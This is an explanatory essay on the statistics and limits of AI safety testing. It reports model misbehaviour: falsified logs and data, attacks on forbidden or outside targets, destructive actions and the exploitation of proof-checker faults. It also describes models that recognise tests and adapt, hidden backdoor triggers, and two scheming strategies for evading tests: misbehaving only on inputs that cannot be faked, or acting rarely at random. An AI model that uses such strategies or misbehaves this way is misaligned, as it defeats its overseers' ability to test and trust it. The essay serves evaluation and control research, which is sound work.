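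The test can stop because the two rates differ. If both were 0.5%, every result would be equally likely under either, and the ratio would stay at 1. With rates of 0.5% and 0.6%, a tester needs 2,929 clean trials to accept the lower one, and the average number of trials when the lower rate is true rises from 1,700 to about 30,000. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) proves that the number of trials any sequential test requires grows at least in proportion to 1 divided by the square of the margin. If the true rate is between the two limits, the test may give either verdict, as with the regulator who used two limits instead of one.

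The stopping rule in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a single limit on the failure rate. After every trial, the tester computes a range around the observed rate and stops when the whole range is on one side of the limit. With the chosen confidence, every range computed during the test contains the true rate. But if the true rate is exactly at the limit, the tester will probably never stop. This particular formula also needs many trials to confirm that failures are rare. It would take about 32,000 trials without a failure to establish a rate below 1% with 95% confidence.

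An ordinary 95% bound is not valid if the tester recomputes it after every trial and stops when it looks good. If a model's rate is exactly 1%, a tester who did this would eventually see the bound dip below 1% and approve the model. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* warns that neither of the two tests it compares is valid for a team that "watches a dashboard and stops when the number looks good". The tester must either fix the stopping rule before the results come in or use a bound that allows for constant checking.

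### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

All these tests score each answer as a 0 or a 1. Kaur points out that a more sensitive score can make it feasible to test for a rare harm, because borderline answers are more common than disastrous ones. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the probability that a model gives to the harmful answer. Even when the model refuses, it gives that answer some probability, which may be one in a thousand for one prompt and one in a billion for another. The highest probabilities in a small test may indicate what will turn up among many more prompts.

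They call the probability that a prompt produces the harmful behaviour its elicitation probability. Their forecast has five steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test prompt. If the harm is one fixed sentence, this takes a single pass through the model, even if the sentence would almost never appear.
2. Turn each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and for each one note what share of the test prompts scored at least as high.
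4. Plot the logarithm of that share against the score and fit a straight line.
5. Extend the line to a share of one in n, where n is the number of prompts expected in use, and convert the score there back into a probability.

As a simplified example of the extrapolation, suppose the highest elicitation probability is typically 10⁻⁶ among 100 prompts and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. A straight line in step 4 means it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in prompts. The highest probability is therefore forecast to be about 0.2% among 10,000 prompts and 1.7% among 100,000.

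The reason to expect a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in big samples. For a wide range of distributions, those values follow one of three patterns, and one of them, the Gumbel pattern, gives a straight line on this plot. Jones and colleagues argue by analogy that elicitation scores should follow the Gumbel pattern, but they do not prove this.

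They tested the method on questions about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological agents, using a language model to write 100,000 prompts about each. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, then measured the actual value. They also tried a simpler method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten.

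Of the misuse forecasts that used 900 prompts to predict the risk at 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the truth. Over all the sample sizes the figure was 72%, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for the simpler method. If the 72% and the 1.7 describe the same forecasts, the 28% that missed must have been off by at least three orders of magnitude on average. A forecast that is too low gives a developer false confidence, and this method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

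The method did better at forecasting how many prompts would exceed a given elicitation probability when none in the sample had. Its average error there was about 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with three to four for the simpler method. In a smaller, more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a key word anywhere in them. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether at least one prompt would produce the word in more than half of its answers.

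They also used the forecasts to choose between two models for writing attack prompts, a cheap one and an expensive one. With the forecasts, they picked the better choice 63% of the time, while always picking the more common winner would have been right 54% of the time. When the choice made more than a hundredfold difference, they were right 79% of the time.

The ten highest-scoring prompts determine the whole line, so a different sample can give a very different forecast. The experiments extended the line by at most three orders of magnitude, though Jones and colleagues expect it to work further out. They drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same distribution, but real attackers change their prompts once they see what works. If a model behaves badly only on an unusual kind of prompt that is missing from the sample, the ten highest scores will not reveal it. A forecast is therefore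 an estimate that depends on an assumption about the untested prompts, while the zero-failure bound needs only random and independent trials.

### Later methods

Jones and colleagues mostly used the probability of one fixed sentence because measuring the probability of any harmful answer takes so many samples. Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples needed with importance sampling. They alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then sample from this unsafe version. To correct for the change, they weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one.

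Suppose the unsafe version gives a harmful answer half the time, and the original is 5,000 times less likely to write each of those answers. The estimate for the original is then ½ × 1/5,000, or one in 10,000. In 500 samples, the unsafe version would produce about 250 harmful answers, while the original would have about a 5% chance of producing at least one. In their experiments, Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling. The method requires access to the model's weights, and it can miss kinds of harm that the unsafe version seldom produces.

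These estimates also depend heavily on how a request is worded. The researchers had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to break anything. For one request, rewording raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. A harm rate for one wording is therefore weak evidence about another wording. Angell and colleagues predicted the worst case among unseen requests fairly well from a 30% sample, but they split the reworded requests at random, so most of the unseen requests were probably variants of ones in the sample.

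Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, found that rare errors tend to cluster. They varied the names and numbers in simple arithmetic problems, and in one problem about juggling balls, 82% of the errors by a small OpenAI model came when a certain fraction was 2/7. Estimating an error rate of one in 100,000 to within about a tenth of its value takes around ten million runs with plain sampling. The researchers reduced the number of runs by a factor of up to 156 by learning which inputs cause errors, sampling those more often and correcting for the oversampling. Models that all scored above 99.9% had error rates that differed by a factor of up to 2.4.

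*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) studies models whose weights are secret by splitting a rare event into several less rare ones. If one prompt in ten gives an unusually long answer, one in ten of those gives a much longer one, and one in ten of those gives an extreme one, then one prompt in 1,000 gives an extreme answer. At each stage, the researchers generate new prompts similar to the worst ones so far. With as few as 200 runs, they estimated how often models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 write excessively long answers. They use greedy decoding, so all the randomness comes from the prompts, which a mathematical formula generates. Eshra and colleagues say that the results are for comparing models and do not estimate how often real users would see the problem.

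OpenAI has tried to forecast how often a new model will misbehave with real users. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took past ChatGPT conversations, had a new model write the next reply, and counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they found that most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in forecasting how often it would use a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Over all 20 kinds, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming the previous model's rates would stay the same, though they did better for the kinds whose rates changed a lot.

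The method relies on plain counting, so it has the same limit as a test set. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million (the chance is about 10%).

### A billion queries

According to Angell and colleagues, people send language models billions of queries every day. If a model has a harm rate of one in a million, the expected number of harmful answers in a billion queries is

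1,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1,000.

In a million queries, the expected number of failures is 1. If the queries are independent, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 63%. Angell and colleagues treat the expected number and this probability as equal in a footnote, but their approximation works only when the expected number is well below 1. In a billion queries, the chance of no failure is about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which is effectively 0.

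Whether 1,000 harmful answers are acceptable depends on what they contain. A company might tolerate 1,000 rude replies, but not 1,000 working recipes for a nerve agent. The average harm rate over all queries can also understate what a determined person can get. If a prompt has a harm rate of one in 10,000, someone who sends it 10,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

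A clean record on 520 prompts is consistent with a harm rate of up to 0.57%, or 5.7 million harmful answers in a billion queries. To lower the bound to one in a million, a tester would need about three million independent trials without a failure. A large company with an automated grader could run that many, but the bound would still allow 1,000 failures in a billion queries. Lowering it to one expected failure in a billion queries would take three billion clean trials, because by the rule of three a test has to be about three times as long as the use it is meant to cover.

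## A model that fails only under conditions rare in testing

Three billion clean trials are evidence about a billion user queries only if users behave like the testers. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) analyzes what happens when they behave differently. One of its examples is a driverless car tested where it seldom snows and then sold where it snows all winter.

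Srivastava describes a model whose behaviour depends on a hidden yes-or-no condition. The condition holds for at most a share ε of test inputs but at least a share δ of inputs in deployment, where δ is larger than ε. When the condition is false, the model gives the same outputs as a safe model. The condition might be the presence of snow, abusive language or a secret phrase, and this does not require deliberate deception.

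### Two models with the same test results

Suppose that a tester draws inputs at random and sees only the model's outputs. The proof compares a safe model with an unsafe one that differs from it only under the condition:

1. On a single test input, the two can behave differently only if the condition holds, which has a chance of at most ε.
2. The chance that it holds for none of m independent test inputs is at least (1 − ε)ᵐ. In that case, the two models produce the same results.
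3. The tester's estimate of the harm in use must then be the same for both models. But the true values differ by at least δL, where L is how much worse the average outcome is under the condition, on a scale from 0 to 1.
4. So the estimate is wrong by at least half of δL for one of the two models.

Srivastava concludes that, for at least one of them, the expected error is at least (δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ. (A tighter version of the last step would give δL/2 in place of δL/4.)

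For example, suppose the condition holds for one test input in 100,000 but for half of all conversations in use, and the model always fails when it holds. The harm rate is then 0.001% in testing and 50% in use. The probability that 10,000 tests all miss the condition is 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. If they do, the zero-failure bound on the harm rate is 0.03%, which is correct for the test inputs, but the harm rate in use is more than a thousand times higher. Srivastava's formula gives an expected error of at least 11 percentage points for at least one of the safe and unsafe models.

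On average, a tester needs 100,000 tests to encounter the condition for the first time, and about 300,000 to have a 95% chance of encountering it. One failure in 300,000 tests would still look like a very rare fault. The proof has only two candidate models, so a single failure identifies the unsafe one and its harm rate. A real tester would also have to find out how often the condition occurs in use.

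### Testers who choose their inputs

A tester who thinks of snow can test the car in snow. Srivastava's second theorem allows for this by letting the tester choose each input after seeing the earlier outputs. The proof defeats such a tester by using a hash function to give each input a random-looking number between 0 and 1. The condition holds where that number is below ε. Each new input has a chance of ε of meeting the condition, however the tester chooses it, so the chance that any of m inputs meets it is at most mε. In the example, even 10,000 well-chosen inputs have at most a 10% chance of including one that meets the condition.

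The guaranteed error is now only (εL/4)(1 − mε), or about two in a million in the example. It is so small because, as Srivastava points out, a condition scattered in this way is on average as rare in use as in testing. The theorem therefore shows that ingenuity doesn't help testers find failures that follow no pattern, but it leaves open whether an ingenious tester could miss a failure that users meet every day.

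A third result does show this, using cryptography. Under standard but unproven assumptions, there are models that misbehave on every input they receive in use, even though no tester with realistic computing power could do noticeably better than guess whether they are safe. The result requires that whoever supplies those inputs holds a secret key the tester lacks, and that the tester cannot run the model's internal check separately. These conditions might hold when a saboteur plants a fault and triggers it later, but not when the trigger is a natural event such as snow.

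Srivastava states that these are deliberately constructed worst cases and that the bounds do not imply that typical trained models contain such a condition. The bounds also assume that the condition leaves no trace in the outputs when it does not hold, whereas a real model's outputs might reveal it even then. It is an open question whether any testing method achieves the smallest errors the theorems allow.

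### Inputs that nobody can list in advance

The inputs of a deployed AI system can, in the literal sense, be enumerated. A file, a web page, the output of a tool and a message from another AI agent all reach a language model as strings, and strings can be put in a numbered list. The difficulty therefore can't be explained by saying that the inputs are literally impossible to enumerate.

No evaluator can list in advance which of these strings a model will receive after release. A coding agent released in December will read programs that people write the following March, and its own earlier actions will partly determine what it reads next. Its developers may also connect it to new tools or retrain it.

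A certificate that covered every string would solve the problem of unknown inputs. For example, a proof that no text up to the maximum length makes a certain model reveal a password would also hold for files that do not exist yet. Without such a proof, testers have to rely on claims about the inputs that will occur, which requires knowing what users, tools and other agents will send.

Brouwer's free choice sequences, in which a person picks the terms one at a time, are an extreme version of this situation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brouwer held that we can know only finitely many terms of such a sequence at any moment. A method that works for all of them must therefore reach its answer from some finite beginning, and must give the same answer for every sequence that begins the same way. This refutes LPO if we also assume that, whenever every sequence has an answer,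 there is such a method for finding it. If every choice is 0, the method must report "all 0s" after reading, say, 500 terms, so it will also report "all 0s", falsely, for a sequence whose first 1 is the 501st term. This is the same argument as the one about 10,000 passes, except that a free choice sequence has no underlying program for the tester to study instead. LLPO fails for the same reason, because the person can put the only 1 in whichever half the method has reported to be all 0s. Markov's principle is consistent with Brouwer's assumptions.

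The comparison fits later changes to a system best, because developers are free to choose the next version. It fits the inputs less well. They come from outside the model, but its fixed weights determine whether it passes or fails on each one, so a proof about the model could settle every result beforehand. The inputs also aren't chosen freely, since last week's traffic is usually a fair guide to next week's. And any actual deployment is finite, so LPO isn't needed to assert that it will either include a failure or not.

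Brouwer also allowed restrictions set in advance. If every term must be 0, anyone can assert that all of them will be. Engineers do something similar when they run an agent on a machine with no network connection. They still can't predict what the agent will try, but they know it won't reach the network, provided the isolation works.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that behaves well only when it believes it is being tested fits Srivastava's description, because the condition under which it fails is naturally rare in testing. Here ε is the share of tests that the model mistakes for real use. If it never made this mistake, no number of tests would expose it.

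Current models still make mistakes when telling tests from real use, though fewer than earlier models did. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether it came from a benchmark or a live product. The researchers calculated how often each model would give a higher "evaluation" score to a randomly chosen test than to a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would give 50%. The models ranged from 76% to 89%, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

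This measures whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they consider the question unprompted. The scores also depend partly on style. Every judge rated transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 as most like real use, and which model wrote a transcript explained about 11% of the variation in scores for real conversations.

A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for a pattern in the internal activity of six open models. They took 16 pairs of prompts, one of each pair telling the model that it was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an evaluator, and averaged the differences in activity. At the best layer, the resulting measure separated benchmark questions from real users' messages with a score above 70% in every model. Yet at least 93.9% of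 each model's answers to the test questions gave no sign that it suspected a test, and the internal measure hardly predicted which answers would. (Benchmark questions differ from ordinary chats in other ways, so the measure may partly reflect subject or style.)

A model's recognition that it is being tested matters for safety testing only if it changes the model's behaviour, and there is evidence that it does. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by OpenAI and a researcher from the testing organisation Apollo Research, reports that the model o3 became more likely to remark during alignment tests that its alignment was being tested. The share of tests with such remarks rose from 2% to 20.6% over a stage of training that was meant only to make o3 more capable and included no alignment tests. Earlier experiments had shown that these remarks affected how often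 o3 misbehaved. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn reports that removing the awareness increased covert misbehaviour and injecting it reduced it.

Training a model to behave better may make such results harder to interpret. In one test that tempts o3 to falsify a log, misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7% between the end of that stage and release, while reasoning about graders and monitors fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about being watched.

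The problem had grown by the time OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) appeared in September. In one test, OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking problems and planted an easier but forbidden target in the surrounding equipment. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attacked the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs at the highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did. Apollo found a similar improvement in a simulated research task, where Sol falsified data in 36% of runs and Astra in 0.17%. But across Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo had only three days for testing, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

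OpenAI also replayed 54,218 past tasks from its own staff, with the new model taking the last turn and another model imitating the tools. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. Astra's output expressed suspicion of a test in 9.6% of these runs, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. Excluding every task in which either model's output expressed such suspicion made little difference, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is somewhat reassuring, but it cannot rule out suspicions that the models did not write down.

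A model's recognition that it is being tested can cast doubt on its failures too. UK AISI gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which an internet connection seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, for instance by trying to insert malicious code into other people's software. Everything was simulated, and Astra often considered that it might be. If Astra attacks only when it correctly believes that the targets are fake, these runs are weaker evidence about what it would do to real ones. But models from other companies had wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them, so a model that attacks only targets it believes are fake could still attack real ones.

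More realistic tests would help only up to a point. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that many of the worst risks arise only in high-stakes work that models probably do not do yet. A model given such work therefore has good reason to infer that it is being tested, however realistic the details. Telling the model that the deployment is real may not work either. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models whose instructions described a real deployment still classified the situation as an evaluation 15% to 55% of the time.

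### Why good behaviour is weak evidence against scheming

A model is scheming if it deliberately tries to get around its developers' safety measures. Buck Shlegeris argues in Redwood Research's *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence that models aren't scheming* that searching for bad behaviour might show that a model is scheming but can provide little evidence that it isn't.

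Suppose a developer gives a new model a 20% chance of being a schemer and wants a test that stops 95% of schemers and only 10% of other models. A non-schemer is 18 times as likely to pass this test as a schemer (90% against 5%), so a pass lowers the chance of scheming to 1.4%. Shlegeris thinks that red-teaming might achieve a factor of 2 instead of 18, which would lower the chance only to 11%, and that even a factor of 10 would be very hard to reach. To reach 10, the developer would have to be more than 90% sure that no schemer could fool the test, and there are at least two simple ways to fool it.

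One way a model could avoid failing in tests is to misbehave only on inputs that nobody could have faked. A model working inside an AI company might wait until it has read a million tokens of material that includes research papers written after its release, the company's current software and the results of experiments it has run itself. Every such input is on the numbered list of strings, but to test the model on one, testers would have to write it before the events it describes happened, without any detail that reveals it as fake.

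The other strategy is to act at random and very rarely, which works even if the model cannot tell tests from real use. Suppose a developer can run a million tests and users will send a billion queries. A model that attempts a catastrophe once in 100 million queries on average has about a 1% chance of being caught in testing, but would make about ten attempts in use. This strategy fails if the model will get only a few chances to do serious damage, because a model that acts so rarely would probably miss them all.

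Searching harder does not solve the problem, because automated attacks can make almost any current model behave badly, and the bad behavior may come from confusion rather than scheming. Insecure code, for instance, could be sabotage or an honest mistake. If testers find nothing, they may not have searched well enough to catch a schemer. Training a model to pass such tests makes the problem worse, because a schemer might learn from it what tests look like.

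### Replies, and evidence from inside the model

All of this assumes a schemer that can think of such a strategy and keep to it in every run. Shlegeris accepts that the first schemers may be careless, in which case simple traps would catch them. The models of 2026 do not seem to be flawless deceivers, since they often write that they suspect a test and sometimes misbehave anyway. But this is evidence about the models that were caught, and a model that carried out either strategy well would have left no such evidence.

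Combining several weak tests probably helps less than multiplying their factors would suggest. Five tests, each worth a factor of 2, would together be worth a factor of 32 if they were independent. They are unlikely to be, because a model that fails only on inputs nobody could fake would pass all five for the same reason.

Shlegeris's alternative is to rely more on AI control, which means arranging a deployment so that even a scheming model would have trouble doing serious harm. Developers may limit what the model can access, or keep testing it while it is in use, when real and artificial inputs are harder to tell apart. They then no longer need to know whether the model is scheming, only whether the measures would work if it were.

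Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that outside evaluators now need access to models' internals because models can recognise tests and adapt to them. Developers already have this access. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its model Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to reach a user's goal, and that the model's internal activity showed awareness that these actions were transgressive. Such evidence could help evaluators tell an honest mistake from a deliberate breach, which they often cannot do from outputs alone.

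Srivastava calculates how much data such a method would need. A probe is a small program that reads a model's internal activity and reports whether the hidden condition holds. Its quality γ is the share of "yes" cases it gets right plus the share of "no" cases it gets right, minus 1. To estimate the harm rate in use to within e, with a chance of error of at most η, the tester needs two samples, one from testing and one from use, each of at least

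(18/(γ²e²)) × ln(12/η)

inputs. A probe that is right 90% of the time in both cases has γ = 0.8. Estimating the harm rate to within five percentage points with 95% confidence then takes about 62,000 inputs of each kind. Estimating it to within one point takes about 1.5 million, and a probe that is right only 70% of the time needs four times as many as the better one.

The method is attractive because this formula does not depend on how rare the condition is in testing. But the derivation has gaps. It uses the test sample to estimate how badly the model behaves under the condition, and if the condition holds for one test input in 100,000, a sample of 62,000 is more likely than not to contain no example of it. The published correction for the probe's mistakes is also wrong in general. If the condition holds in 10% of uses, the model fails in exactly those uses, and the probe is right 90% of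 the time, the formulas give a harm rate of about 1.2% instead of 10%.

Much of the method's advantage also comes from having inputs from real use. The tester with a probe has thousands of them, while Srivastava's black-box tester had none. Anyone who can get such inputs and recognise a harmful output could run the model on about 740 of them and count the failures, which gives the same accuracy without looking inside the model. A probe is more useful for harms that are hard to see in the output, such as subtle sabotage. But the tester then has to know how accurate the probe is, and measuring that takes examples in which the condition is known to hold. Researchers can build models with a planted condition and practise on them, but Shlegeris doubts that anybody could be confident enough that a real schemer would look the same.

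## Machine-checked proofs for 123 software libraries

A condition that is rare in testing can hide a failure from a very long series of tests, but not from a proof that covers every input. For ordinary software, such a proof usually relies on an invariant, a statement about the program's state (the contents of its memory and its place in the code) that stays true throughout every run. Kang and Kim list what one has to prove about it:

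1. It holds in every state in which the program can start.
2. No step of the program can make it false.
3. The program cannot fail while it is true.

If it is true at the start, then by point 2 it is true after one step, after two, and so on for as long as the program runs. Each point concerns a single state or a single step, so one can prove it from the code without tracing any run.

### A program that counts before it copies

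Suppose a program copies the nonzero numbers from a list. On its first pass through the list, it counts these numbers and reserves that many storage slots, c. On the second pass, it writes each nonzero number into the next free slot. The proof must rule out a write beyond the last slot. Programmers call this a buffer overflow, and attackers can use it to overwrite other data in memory.

Let k be the number of slots filled so far on the second pass, and let r be the number of non-zero numbers still to come. The invariant is k + r = c. For the list 7, 0, 4, the program reserves two slots, and the second pass goes like this:

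| | k | r | k + r |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| After reading 7 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| After reading 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| After reading 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The table is a test of one list. The proof covers all of them:

1. At the start, k is 0 and r equals c, because the first pass has just counted these numbers.
2. Reading a zero changes neither k nor r. Reading any other number raises k by 1 and lowers r by 1, so the sum stays the same.
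3. The program writes only when it has reached a number that isn't zero, so r is at least 1 just before it writes. Then k is at most c − 1, and there is a free slot.

Finding the invariant is usually the hard part. The more natural choice, "k is at most c", is true in every run, but the proof would fail at point 2. It does not rule out the case where all the slots are full and another non-zero number comes next, and the following step would then make it false. The prover has to add the information about r. For the Goldbach program, the obvious invariant is that every even number checked so far is the sum of two primes, and nobody can prove that the next step preserves it.

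An invariant does not show that a program finishes. Proving that it finishes requires a quantity that decreases with every step and cannot decrease forever, such as the number of list entries still to read.

The counting program is a simplified version of real code. The company Runtime Verification proved that the counting pass in one parser never counts fewer items than the later pass writes. Breaking this rule caused the Linux vulnerability CVE-2024-53104, in which the count left out a kind of item that the program later stored. If the first pass in the example skipped every 7, the list 7, 0, 4 would get one slot, k + r would be 2 at the start, and the second write would overflow. An attempted proof would fail at point 1, and this list is a witness.

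### From fuzz tests to proofs

Proofs about real software used to take a huge amount of work. The best-known example is the proof of seL4, a small operating system kernel. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying the kernel's 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or about 23 lines of proof for each line of code.

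In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic did the work with Theorem, a company that specialises in such proofs. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing, which means running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes.

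Each fuzz test contains a small program that passes a string of bytes to the library. The test implies a universal safety claim, that no string of bytes makes this program crash. Anthropic turned these implied claims into formal statements, Claude wrote the proofs, and the proof checker Rocq checked them. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 test programs and every input under 64 megabytes, and they rule out crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks.

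The fuzz tests and the proofs thus share a specification, so the project is an unusually direct comparison of a clean record with a certificate. The clean records were misleading. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, says that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, some of which had gone undetected for years. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

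Where Claude had to patch a library first, the certificate covers only the patched code, so people using the earlier version stay exposed until they get the fix. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends starting with small, widely used codebases and making concrete plans for getting people to adopt the verified code. Anthropic is also publishing the claims that Claude failed to prove. Each of these has neither a certificate nor a witness, unless someone has found a bug that violates it.

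The proofs run to about 180 million lines. A test program of 18,000 machine instructions needed around 600,000 lines, or about 33 for each instruction. Anthropic says that the work took a few weeks, but that is calendar time for a large computing effort, so it can't be compared directly with the 20 person-years of human labour that went into seL4. The seL4 proof also shows that the kernel does everything a detailed specification requires, whereas most of the new proofs show only that a program does not crash. A few show more. For example, OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the published standard.

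Many engineers believe that a program has to be designed with its proof in mind. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* explains one reason. A correct formal description of a program can still be very hard to prove anything about, because provers handle some ways of writing it much better than others. The proofs for the 123 libraries are evidence that AI can now overcome this difficulty for existing code, at least when the property is as simple as not crashing.

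### Inputs under 64 megabytes

If we list all inputs from shortest to longest, a proof for inputs under 64 megabytes shows that the first N results are all 0, where N has more than 150 million digits. A red team that has run the first 10,000 inputs and got 0 each time has shown the same for N = 10,000, provided the system always treats the same input the same way. Both checks are complete for the claims they support because they cover every input in the stated set.

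A failure can lie beyond the limit. Suppose the copying program keeps its count in 32 bits, so that the count returns to 0 after 4,294,967,295. If a list contains exactly one more non-zero number than that, the count is 0, the program reserves no slots, and the first write overflows. The claim for lists of every length is therefore false, but a proof for lists under 64 megabytes is still valid because no such list can hold enough numbers to reset the counter.

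Proving the claim for all sizes requires a single proof in which the size is a variable, like the one for the copying program with an unlimited counter. Separate proofs for 128 megabytes, 256 megabytes and so on would never cover every size.

The smaller claim is enough for many purposes, because whoever runs the software can enforce the limit. If a website rejects files of 64 megabytes or more before they reach the library, the proof covers every file that the library receives. A red team that has tested 10,000 prompts cannot use the same approach, because a chatbot that accepted only those prompts would not be useful.

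### What a proof still depends on

Kang and Kim argue that a proof of safety shifts the remaining risk to four places: the proof checker, the logical theory, the specification, and the match between the proved model and the deployed system.

A proof checker is a program and can have bugs. The computer scientist Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the checker is so small and well verified that it is "virtually impossible to sneak an invalid proof past" it. That argument looks less safe now, because two 2026 releases of Lean repaired faults that let its kernel, the small core that checks every step, accept invalid proofs. Version 4.32.1 fixed one that somebody had found with the help of an OpenAI model. Version 4.34.0 fixed three more found through adversarial testing by AI, one of which an OpenAI agent had used to produce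 two different "proofs" of a contradiction.

Any statement can be proved from a contradiction, so anyone who knew of this fault could have obtained a certificate for any program. The danger is greater when AI systems write the proofs, because a system trained to get proofs accepted might come across such a fault and use it. "The kernel never accepts an invalid proof" is itself a universal safety claim, and Kang and Kim point out that nobody has a certificate for it. People can run the proof through a second, independently written checker, as happened with the Riemann hypothesis, or keep the kernel small enough to read. Rocq checked the proofs about the 123 libraries, so the faults in Lean did not affect them.

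A perfect checker establishes only that a claim follows from the axioms of some theory. If the theory is inconsistent, the proof is worthless. Kang and Kim show that for safety claims of this kind, consistency is enough to guarantee that a proved claim is true. Suppose the theory proves that the copying program never overflows, but a certain list makes it overflow at step 900. The theory can also prove that this list causes an overflow, by working through the 900 steps. The theory is then inconsistent, because it proves both a statement and its negation.

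By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency, so we always depend on some unproved assumption. The risk that the theory is inconsistent is probably the smallest of the four. All the proofs in a theory rely on the same consistency assumption, which logicians have studied for a century, whereas each new program raises a new safety question. A bad axiom added to a particular proof is a more likely problem, and it is easy to check for. Anthropic reports that its computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem uses only Lean's three standard axioms. A separate tool confirmed that the theorem proved is the same as the one in Lean's main mathematical library.

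The specification is harder to check, because no tool can compare it with what people want. A login page that accepts every password may never crash. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls such faults logic bugs, meaning behaviour that conflicts with the unwritten rules for how the software should work. Logic bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect, and a proof that the program never crashes does not rule them out.

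Stronger specifications are possible, but someone has to get them right. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) report that Google's AI agents proved several security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal, including that it keeps the initial exchange of keys secret. The proofs run to about 6.5 million lines, which nobody needs to read. But they depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description, and an error there could make a valid proof meaningless. An agent wrote the specifications under human guidance.

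In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss an engineer at Anthropic who asked Claude to describe a software package formally and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs but say it does not establish whether the code is correct. They argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the bottleneck becomes choosing the right specification, model and assumptions.

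A proof about a model of a system protects users only if the real system can do nothing that the model can't. The proofs about the 123 libraries describe programs that run one task at a time, with a fixed amount of memory, on a model of Linux and of a RISC-V processor. Most computers and phones have other processors, which run different machine code compiled from the same source, and the proofs don't cover that code. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a similar proof about a whole Linux program for x86, the type of processor in most PCs and servers. That proof is about the finished machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler that produced it.

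The software around a verified program can also fail. According to the programming blog kirancodes.me, ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a compression program, and proved it correct in Lean. A tester then ran it on 105 million inputs. According to the results quoted in jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), the tester found no memory errors in the program itself, but did find two bugs outside what the proofs covered. At least one was in the runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs rely on.

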